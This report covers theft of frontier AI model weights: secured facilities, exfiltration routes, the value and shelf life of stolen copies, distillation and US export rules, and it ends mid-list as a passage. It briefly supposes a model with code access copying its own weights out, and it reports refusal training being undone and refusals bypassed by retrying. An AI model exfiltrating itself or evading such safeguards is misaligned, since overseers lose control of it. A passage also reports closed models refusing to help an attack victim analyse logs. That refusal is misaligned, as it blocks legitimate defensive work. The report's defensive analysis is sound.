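# Removing advanced AI models from secured facilities: the danger, the law and the safeguards

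## Model weights, secured facilities and the ways a model can leave

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers set during its training. A developer stores them as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. AI companies guard these files because they cost a great deal to produce and very little to reuse. Governments now care about them too because the most capable current models, known as frontier models, may affect national security. In security, exfiltration means the unauthorised copying of data to a place outside its holder's control. Someone who exfiltrates a frontier model's weights can use the model without the developer's permission and without an account on its website.

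### What weights are and what it takes to run them

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one such connection. At the start of training, the weights hold no useful information. The training program feeds the network a piece of text, compares the network's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds of training then refine the model for particular uses. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading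 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computation than training it. The weights no longer need correcting, so the computer only passes the user's request through the network and reads off the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A common rule of thumb is about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token in training and about two in use. Training a model with one trillion weights, all of them active, on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A thousand-token reply from that model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵, or one thirty-billionth as many.

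The price of running a model is also far lower than the price of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Those figures are old, and newer models that reason at length before answering use more computing power per answer. Running a very large model requires several specialised chips working together, because its weights do not fit in an ordinary computer's memory. Even so, a group that could not afford to train a frontier model may well be able to run one.

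The file of model weights is small compared with the effort that produced it. For example, a model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), would take up 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte. A portable drive of that capacity fits in a pocket. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would need two terabytes. RAND also estimated that frontier models reach terabytes, and it counted their size as a help to the defender because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. That is true of a monitored network connection, but size offers much less protection against someone carrying a drive out in a bag.

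In May 2025, an OpenAI representative brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, for installation on a supercomputer there. The weights travelled in locked metal briefcases under armed guard, according to Joshua Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

### Closed-weight and open-weight models

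Developers differ in how much access they give others to their models, and Bengio and colleagues rank the options from least to most open. At the least open level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, customers can use it through an app, send it requests from their own software, or pay the developer to adjust it for them, while the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents. Models at all these levels, including Anthropic's Claude, are closed-weight. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights. Some developers also publish the training data and code.

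Chinese developers in particular have adopted open weights. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* see this as one reason the gap between Chinese and American models is closing. Exfiltration is a problem only for closed-weight models because, as RAND observes, securing particular copies no longer has any value once a developer has published the weights. Publication is also irreversible, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

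### Three meanings of "controlled"

Discussions of AI security often refer to "controlled" models, and the word can mean three things.

In everyday use, "control" of model weights means security. The company that owns the weights decides who can access the file and keeps everyone else out with locks, passwords and encryption. Control includes custody, which is responsibility for where the copies are, who can access them and what records the company keeps.

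In export law, a model is controlled if a state requires a licence to send it abroad or, in some cases, to release it to a foreign person inside the country. From January 2025 until November 2026, the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses, included a category for the weights of certain closed-weight models.

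Government classification is different again, because a state declares information secret and restricts it to people it has cleared. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that its copy of o3 was running on a classified network by August 2025. OpenAI was selling public access to the same model at the time, so the secrecy applied mainly to the laboratory's network and the weapons data on it rather than to o3 itself.

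A model can therefore be controlled in one sense but not in others. A company may heavily guard weights that no export rule covers and no government has classified. Weights that require a licence may also be stored on a badly protected server, since the requirement does not itself prevent theft.

### A secured facility in outline

Companies keep weights mostly in data centres, and the protection varies widely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out detailed draft requirements for the highest level on RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 (protection against amateur attackers) to SL5 (protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states). The draft is a plan for 2028 or 2029, and parts of it differ greatly from current practice.

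Visitors would enter such a facility through a vestibule that stops one person from slipping in behind another. The building follows US government rules for rooms holding classified intelligence, including shielding against radio signals that leak from equipment. Inside, an air gap separates the computer network from the outside world. Within that network, the machines that need direct access to protected weights, whether to train the model, run it or study its workings, sit in isolated areas called weight enclaves. Only code that the organisation has tested and signed may run there. Each enclave stays within a single building, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection restricts how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights. Staff may enter the protected zones unescorted only after the deepest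 level of vetting, and then only in pairs.

Much of this copies how governments protect state secrets, but without the legal force. A company's chief security officer replaces the government accreditor, and the company's own vetting replaces a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states, or whether governments would have to take part.

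Most weights are kept in less orderly places. A model that serves paying customers has to be reachable online, which rules out a complete air gap. It also needs many copies, and any poorly guarded copy can undo the protection of the main one. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that companies run their models on rented chips, in shared data centres and across many regions, and that the copies in use stay unchanged over millions of requests. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, though she expected companies to scale this back.

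### How weights can leave

RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world, on computer systems of many kinds. For the purposes of law and defence, it is enough to distinguish the routes by which the weights go out:

- **Copying over a network.** The data leave through a connection to the outside, sent by an intruder or by someone who works there. The transfer may leave traces in the records of network traffic.
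- **Carrying out storage media.** A person copies the file to a drive and takes the drive out of the building. An air gap is no obstacle to this, which is why strict facilities also control people and objects at the door.
- **Taking hardware.** Someone removes a server or disk that already has the weights on it. RAND's list of physical threats extends to armed break-ins and military takeover.
- **Passing on by an authorised person.** An employee, contractor or business partner who may lawfully handle the weights gives them to someone who may not. Bribery or blackmail can lie behind this, and so can a job applicant whom a rival or a foreign service has placed in the company.

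The routes overlap, since a disloyal employee needs a drive or a network connection to take the weights out. Authorisation still matters because someone with a valid reason to open the file sets off fewer alarms than a stranger, and the law may treat the two differently.

### Distillation, remote use and stolen know-how

Three other ways of gaining from somebody else's model leave the weights where they are.

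Distillation means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities but has its own weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way on as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself surpass the best existing models. RAND includes it among its 38 methods because its study covers mimicry of weights as well as theft. Securing the weight file does not prevent distillation, however, because a distiller needs only the answers that a service gives its customers. In September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling models in this way on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

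In remote use, a person sends requests to the developer's machines and gets answers back. Someone in another country can use a frontier model this way, perhaps with a stolen password, without holding a copy. The developer can log what the person does, refuse requests, change the model or close the account. It has none of these powers over a copy on someone else's computers.

Research know-how is harder to contain than weights. A model's architecture, meaning the layout of its network, takes up so little space that it can leave, in RAND's words, "in the mind of an engineer", and many more people need to know it. Thiergart said that a valuable research secret may amount to a couple of lines of code. Limits on outgoing data that would delay a terabyte for months would not slow the theft of something that small. But a thief who has only the know-how must still find the chips, data and staff to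 train a model, a step that stolen weights make unnecessary.

Some know-how is dangerous even without access to a model. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US National Security Agency of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal these research results, which a spy could do without removing any model weights from their enclave.

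### Who might take a model

Bengio and colleagues say that those who might take a model range from amateur hackers to nation-states. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a more specific list, published by Anthropic, of the groups that one of the company's security standards is meant to keep out: politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list leaves out states that design an operation to target one company, and Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against state-level thieves.

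A criminal may want to sell a model or misuse it. A competitor could adapt a stolen model or offer it to its own customers, at almost none of the original development cost. States have strategic motives and far greater resources. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an opponent equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND adds that a company has a much harder time defending against its own government, because that government can use its legal and physical power at home.

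Insiders, people who misuse their authorised access, can act alone or for any of these outside parties. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats, particularly those from the most capable states, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

Finally, the model itself could take the weights. Developers now let AI models write and run code inside their own networks. A model with this access might try to copy its own weights elsewhere, either in pursuit of an aim its developers did not intend or under an attacker's influence. Thiergart and colleagues class this as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of it, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

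### Why the owner may not notice

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and working as before, and the copy is identical to it. Unless the thief took hardware, an inventory of the building would find nothing missing. The owner learns of the theft from access records, unusual network traffic or the copy turning up elsewhere, and a careful thief will try to avoid all three. Recovery is uncertain because police can seize a drive but cannot easily show that it held the only copy.

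Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND did count at least one earlier, irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best, and arguably two. A Meta language model appeared online in 2023, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that one of the company's models had leaked. Both leaks came to light because the weights were in public view, but a spy service would want to keep its copy hidden. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. The absence of a confirmed theft is therefore rather weak evidence that no state has a stolen frontier model, though it is decent evidence that no thief has published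 one.

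## Why a copy outside the facility is dangerous, and what it is worth to its holder

Governments and AI companies that treat the removal of model weights as a serious danger give several reasons. The owner cannot get a copy back. Its holder can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used or close the holder's account. The model may help with cyberattacks, weapons work or military planning. The holder also avoids the cost of training, and a state that takes a rival's best model may close a strategic gap. These claims are all true to some degree, but a copy's worth also depends on how many chips its holder has, how soon a similar model becomes free to download, and what the holder could have got without stealing anything.

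### No way to recall a copy

The usual example of leaked model weights is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. In early March someone posted the files online, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent, where each downloader also supplies the file to others. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this did not remove copies people had already downloaded. RAND describes the leak as irreversible. A few months later Meta published LLaMA's successor with open weights.

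The LLaMA leak is good evidence that a leak is permanent, but it does little to show that one is dangerous, because the model's abilities were modest by today's standards and nobody has traced a disaster to it. The model spread so widely because the person who leaked it wanted to share it. A spy service would keep its copy to itself, so it could in principle delete the only stolen copy. But the owner would have no way to check that it had, and a government that wanted the model enough to steal it would have little reason to give it up.

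### The loss of safeguards and monitoring

Besides monitoring requests and closing accounts, developers of closed-weight models train the models to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When someone finds a way around these measures, the developer can fix the problem for every user at once or withdraw the model.

Most of a developer's safeguards depend on controlling access to the model. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans stop working reliably once the weights are public, and that people who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily. The same applies to a stolen copy, because its holder is also free of the developer's supervision. Safeguards did little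 to hinder AISI's tests of open-weight models. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by trying again.

The difference between a stolen copy and a closed service is real but easy to overstate, because people also get around the safeguards of closed services, at least until the developer notices. The holder of a stolen copy does not run that risk, and their requests stay private.

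### What the abilities could do

Cyberattack is the best-documented danger. AISI tests models on simulated computer networks, where the model must plan and carry out a whole attack without human help. One, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Concern about such abilities was behind a US order restricting two Anthropic models that June. However, the simulated networks have no human defenders and models are not penalised for setting off alarms, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

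*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Because GLM 5.3 is open-weight, an attacker could do this without stealing any weights.

The public evidence is thinner for weapons work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that an earlier Z.AI model, GLM-5.2, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. This finding concerns the model's safeguards and doesn't establish how much its answers would help someone make a weapon. The usefulness of such models for military planning is even harder to judge from outside. Los Alamos wanted o3 on its own supercomputer, which suggests that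 states find such models useful for secret work, but we can learn little from public tests about how useful they are.

### Money saved and ground gained

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. RAND cites a reported training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, a model from 2023. To run a stolen model, RAND says, the thief needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

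A thief saves the $200 million training cost only if it would otherwise have trained such a model itself. A criminal gang would never have done that, so it would gain an ability it could not otherwise have had. For a rich state, the time saved may matter more than the money. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). China could remove most of such a lead in one operation by stealing the best American model.

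A thief who copied the model would not pull ahead of its American owner, because the owner would still have the model and the team that built it. To keep up, the thief would have to steal the next model too, or learn enough from the first to build its own.

### Models that can do AI research

The argument changes if the stolen model can itself improve AI. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its AI research. They note that OpenAI had announced that it expected automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive had written that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. A company with such a model might earn more by using it for research than by selling access to it. Other states would then have strong reasons to acquire the model or stop a rival from having it.

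Suppose, for example, the owner's research is six months of ordinary progress ahead of a rival's, and the new model doubles the pace of research for anyone who can run it on enough chips. Without a theft, the lead grows by one month every month and reaches twelve months after half a year. Now suppose the rival steals the model at the start and takes two months to deploy it. In that time the owner makes four months' worth of progress and the rival makes two, so the lead grows to eight months. From then on both work at double pace, and the lead stays at eight months.

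The condition about chips matters a great deal because AI research involves experiments, which need computing power beyond what the model uses. If the rival had fewer chips and its research sped up by only half, it would lose half a month of progress every month, even with an identical model. A thief with plenty of chips and a weak model therefore has the most to gain.

### Fear of theft as a reason to hurry

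The prospect of theft could do harm even if no theft takes place. A developer with a six-month lead might want to spend three months testing a new model before deploying it. If a rival steals the weights when testing begins and deploys them two months later, the rival will be using the model before the developer does. A developer that expects this has a reason to cut testing short, and its government has a reason to encourage it to do so. With good security, the developer could take more time to test.

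The argument is weak where it assumes that the leader would slow down if theft were not a threat. Companies also hurry because of customers, investors and competitors that do not steal. Tighter security can slow research too, so a company in a close race may neglect security to save time, just as it cuts testing. A rival state that cannot steal a model might try sabotage instead. The argument still gives a good reason to protect weights, but protecting them would not by itself end a race.

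### The hardware a taker needs

To run a stolen model, its holder needs chips with enough memory to load it. Developers of the leading closed models do not usually publish their sizes, but a large open-weight model indicates the scale. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026). At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 35 of them. The newer B200 has about 180 gigabytes, so 16 of them (two standard servers) would just hold the weights. The holder would need more memory than this, because the chips also have to store the text they are working on. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the number of chips needed for the weights, perhaps with some loss of quality.

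Many large models need a lot of memory but relatively little computing power, because they use a design called mixture of experts, in which the network has many separate parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion for each token, according to data from Epoch AI. An operator has to hold all the weights in memory but needs the computing power for fewer than a tenth of them.

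A few servers, at several hundred thousand dollars each, could therefore run one copy of a very large model. Whether that is enough depends on what the holder wants to do with it. AISI's attacks on simulated networks cost roughly $85 per run of 100 million tokens with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten thousand runs would cost $850,000. A state could easily pay that, and a large criminal group probably could too.

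Wider use soon becomes expensive. If a government gave the model to a million officials, engineers and soldiers, and each used a million tokens a day, together they would use as many tokens every day as all ten thousand of those runs. At the same price per token, a year would cost about $310 million, more than the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. A thief with its own chips could pay less, since the price presumably includes the seller's profit, or more if its engineers ran the model inefficiently. A thief who wants to use a model on a national scale therefore saves the cost of training but still has to pay for a large number of chips.

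Those chips are in short supply. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The US also restricts exports of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies seem to have obtained some, through smuggling or otherwise. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis of published weights, found numerical patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April. The patterns show how the companies created the weights, which supports but does not prove the conclusion that they trained the models on Blackwell chips. A Chinese state agency with a stolen model could therefore probably find enough hardware to use it for espionage or a research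 project.

Waiting is a cheaper option for small groups. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. These models were newer and more efficient, so a group that waited would not need the original weights or the servers to run them.

### How fast a copy loses its advantage

A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while other developers catch up. Its advantage over freely available models ends when an open-weight model matches it. If open-weight models trail by six months and the thief takes two months to deploy the copy, the advantage lasts four months. For a model stolen on the day of its release, the sum is simply the gap minus the deployment time. A theft before release adds to the advantage, and a later theft reduces it:

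advantage = gap + time before release − deployment time

With the same gap and deployment time, a thief who took the model three months before its release would have a seven-month advantage (6 + 3 − 2), while one who took it three months after release would have a one-month advantage (6 − 3 − 2).

The advantage appears even shorter in the latest figures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index combining many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but a thief could use Kimi instead.

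The gap on any given day includes the time since the last open-weight release. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, only 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. By this measure, someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day and took 60 days to deploy it would have had a four-day advantage.

Other measures give longer gaps. For each day in the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three in its earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the gap rose to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

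The gap in cyber ability matters more to the security argument than the gap in general ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on its simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the cyber gap.

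| Source | Models or period | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 edition | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
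| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |

Lambert warned in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single number can hide large differences between abilities. In July 2026, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding (writing the visible part of websites and apps). Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models at cyberattack. A thief who stole Fable 5 that month would have gained nothing for front-end coding but might have gained a lot for cyberattack.

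The real gaps may also be larger than the published ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public tests. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, which are missing from the comparison but could be taken by a thief inside the company's network.

A copy remains dangerous after its holder's advantage ends. If it can break into a hospital's network today, it can still do so next year unless somebody repairs the network. But once everyone can download an equally capable model, the theft no longer adds to the danger. AISI regards the gap before then as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A thief gets those abilities early, while the repairs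 are still under way. If defenders need six months and the thief deploys a copy in two, they lose four months of preparation.

### Distillation as an alternative to theft

A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities by distilling it. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, issued on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

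The six companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and had used intermediaries and shared subscriptions to get around the American companies' restrictions. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they consider it the core of the six companies' strategy and say it greatly reduced the time and money those companies needed. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

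Some of the dates in the advisory do not fit together. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, according to Epoch AI's data. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so this data probably affected only the last stage of training. These problems call for some caution about the details, but the agencies are not alone in making the general accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year.

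China rejected the charge the next day. Its foreign ministry urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress in AI to its own technological strength and called for more cooperation. Later that month, China warned of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

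If the agencies are right, a company that can train large models has less need to steal weights. Distillation is less risky than breaking into a data centre, and the company can repeat it whenever a new model comes out. The company also ends up with a model it understands and can develop further.

But a distiller learns only from the answers it can get. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distilled models do not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattack. This would make sense if the American services refused the most dangerous questions, leaving Moonshot with few examples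 to learn from. Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and ask the model any question, including those.

A company that combines distillation with its own research can surpass the model it distils, at least at some tasks. Moonshot allegedly trained K3 partly on Fable 5's answers, and K3 had already beaten Fable 5 at front-end coding when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could "never get ahead" because it distils American models. His claim, which went further than Kratsios's, would be true of a company that did nothing but copy.

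American companies can also fight distillation. The agencies recommend that they look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. These measures don't work against someone who has the weights. A distiller also can't learn from a model that its developer has never offered to customers. If companies keep their best research models for internal use, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, theft will be the only direct way to get those models' abilities. Distillation therefore makes stealing released models less important, at least for well-equipped competitors, but doesn't make stealing unreleased ones less important.

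### Know-how is harder to contain than weights

Research techniques are another target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the methods and design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A thief who obtained the latest techniques could save years of work and use them in every model they trained afterwards, whereas a stolen model gradually goes out of date.

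Like RAND's earlier report, the study finds that know-how is harder to contain than weights. It identifies 44 ways to obtain know-how, and a conversation or a visible screen can be enough to reveal it. The participating experts rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

A company that locks up its weights can still lose its lead if its staff pass on its techniques. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat securing the weights as the starting point for protecting techniques. The extra measures needed to protect techniques are more intrusive, because they restrict what people may discuss, read and attend as well as who may open a file.

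### The case against trying to contain models

Critics of containment point to the short gap between open and closed models. If anyone can download a similar model after three to seven months, locking up the original does not keep its abilities from anyone for long. Training is also getting cheaper. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a $200 million training run would cost $25 million after two years at constant chip prices, and many more organisations could afford it. They conclude that dangerous abilities will spread whatever the leading companies do, and that governments should focus on adapting by repairing software faster, protecting hospitals and power grids, and planning for attackers who have good models.

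Advocates of open weights add that containment does harm. AISI itself says that users can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. Mozilla cites a Māori broadcaster building speech models for its own language and East African farmers who diagnose crop disease on a phone without a signal. Such users would lose out if fear of dangerous models led governments to restrict open weights in general. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

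Open models can also help defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus refused to analyse the records of the attack, so Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, according to James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The closed models' safeguards had hindered the victim's investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has argued that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

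Containment is temporary, as proponents of adaptation argue, but adapting takes time, and a few extra months can be valuable. A company that finds a serious weakness in widely used software needs to write a fix and get it to users before attackers can exploit the weakness. Theft of a model shortens the time available to do this. Protecting weights therefore makes it easier to prepare for the spread of similar models. It is harder to say how much money and inconvenience the extra months justify, particularly for a model that open-weight developers will soon match.

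The benefits of open weights are a good argument for letting developers publish their models, but not for letting anyone take a model that its developer has decided not to publish. A developer can test a model before release and withhold or delay versions that seem too dangerous, whereas a thief may take a version that has had no such tests, and a leak cannot be undone. The critics' case is strongest against expensive protection for models close to the open-weight frontier. It is weakest against protecting unreleased models with dangerous abilities that no open-weight model has yet reached.

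## US export rules on model weights, from the 2025 rule to its repeal

In January 2025 the US government added to export law a similar distinction between publishing a model and taking one. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required companies to get a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models abroad, while leaving developers free to publish weights for everyone. The rule was mainly about AI chips and came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the EAR. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it repealed most of it on 19 November 2026. No entry on the US export list now names model weights, but exporters still need a licence to send them to certain countries and recipients.

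### How the EAR work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to all items in the United States, all items of US origin wherever they are, and some foreign-made items that contain US parts or depend on US technology. An item can be a physical object, software or technology. A file of weights on a server in California is therefore subject to the EAR, and so is a copy of that file in Frankfurt. The owner does not necessarily need a licence to move the file, because most US exports do not require one.

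To find out, an exporter first classifies the item. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Exporters can usually classify an item themselves, or they can ask BIS for a ruling. An item that is subject to the EAR but fits no entry falls into a catch-all class called EAR99.

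The exporter then checks whether that class of item needs a licence for the destination country, and whether a licence exception applies. An exception is a standing permission for exports that meet certain conditions. Finally, the exporter checks the recipient and the intended use, because some recipients and uses require a licence even for EAR99 items.

Four kinds of movement can need a licence:

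- **Export** means sending or taking an item out of the United States by any means, including over the internet or in a suitcase.
- **Reexport** means sending it from one foreign country to another.
- **In-country transfer** means a change of user or use within one foreign country.
- **Deemed export** means releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The EAR treat this as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. US citizens, permanent residents of the US and people with refugee status or asylum there do not count as foreign persons.

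AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the rule on deemed exports matters to them. Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco can require the same licence as sending it to Beijing. The rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and it isn't obvious which of these a file of weights resembles. BIS settled the question in 2025 by listing weights as technology.

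The 2025 rule put no new restrictions on using a model remotely through apps or programming interfaces. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS has long treated shipping code abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export. BIS has not treated letting foreigners use software on an American server as an export, provided that they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A customer in Brazil can therefore send questions to a model in Virginia and receive answers without the model being exported.

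### Published information and encrypted data

The EAR do not apply to most published technology and software, meaning technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may send them to any country without an export licence for the weights themselves.

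The definition of "published" does not specify whether the person who posts a file must have the right to do so. If a thief put a closed model's weights online, the first upload could break export rules, but it is less clear whether people who later shared the public copy would also break them. The storage conditions in the 2025 rule made an exception only for "intentional publication", which suggests BIS had the developer's own decision in mind.

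Encrypted data has a separate exclusion. Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

1. The data is unclassified.
2. It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it.
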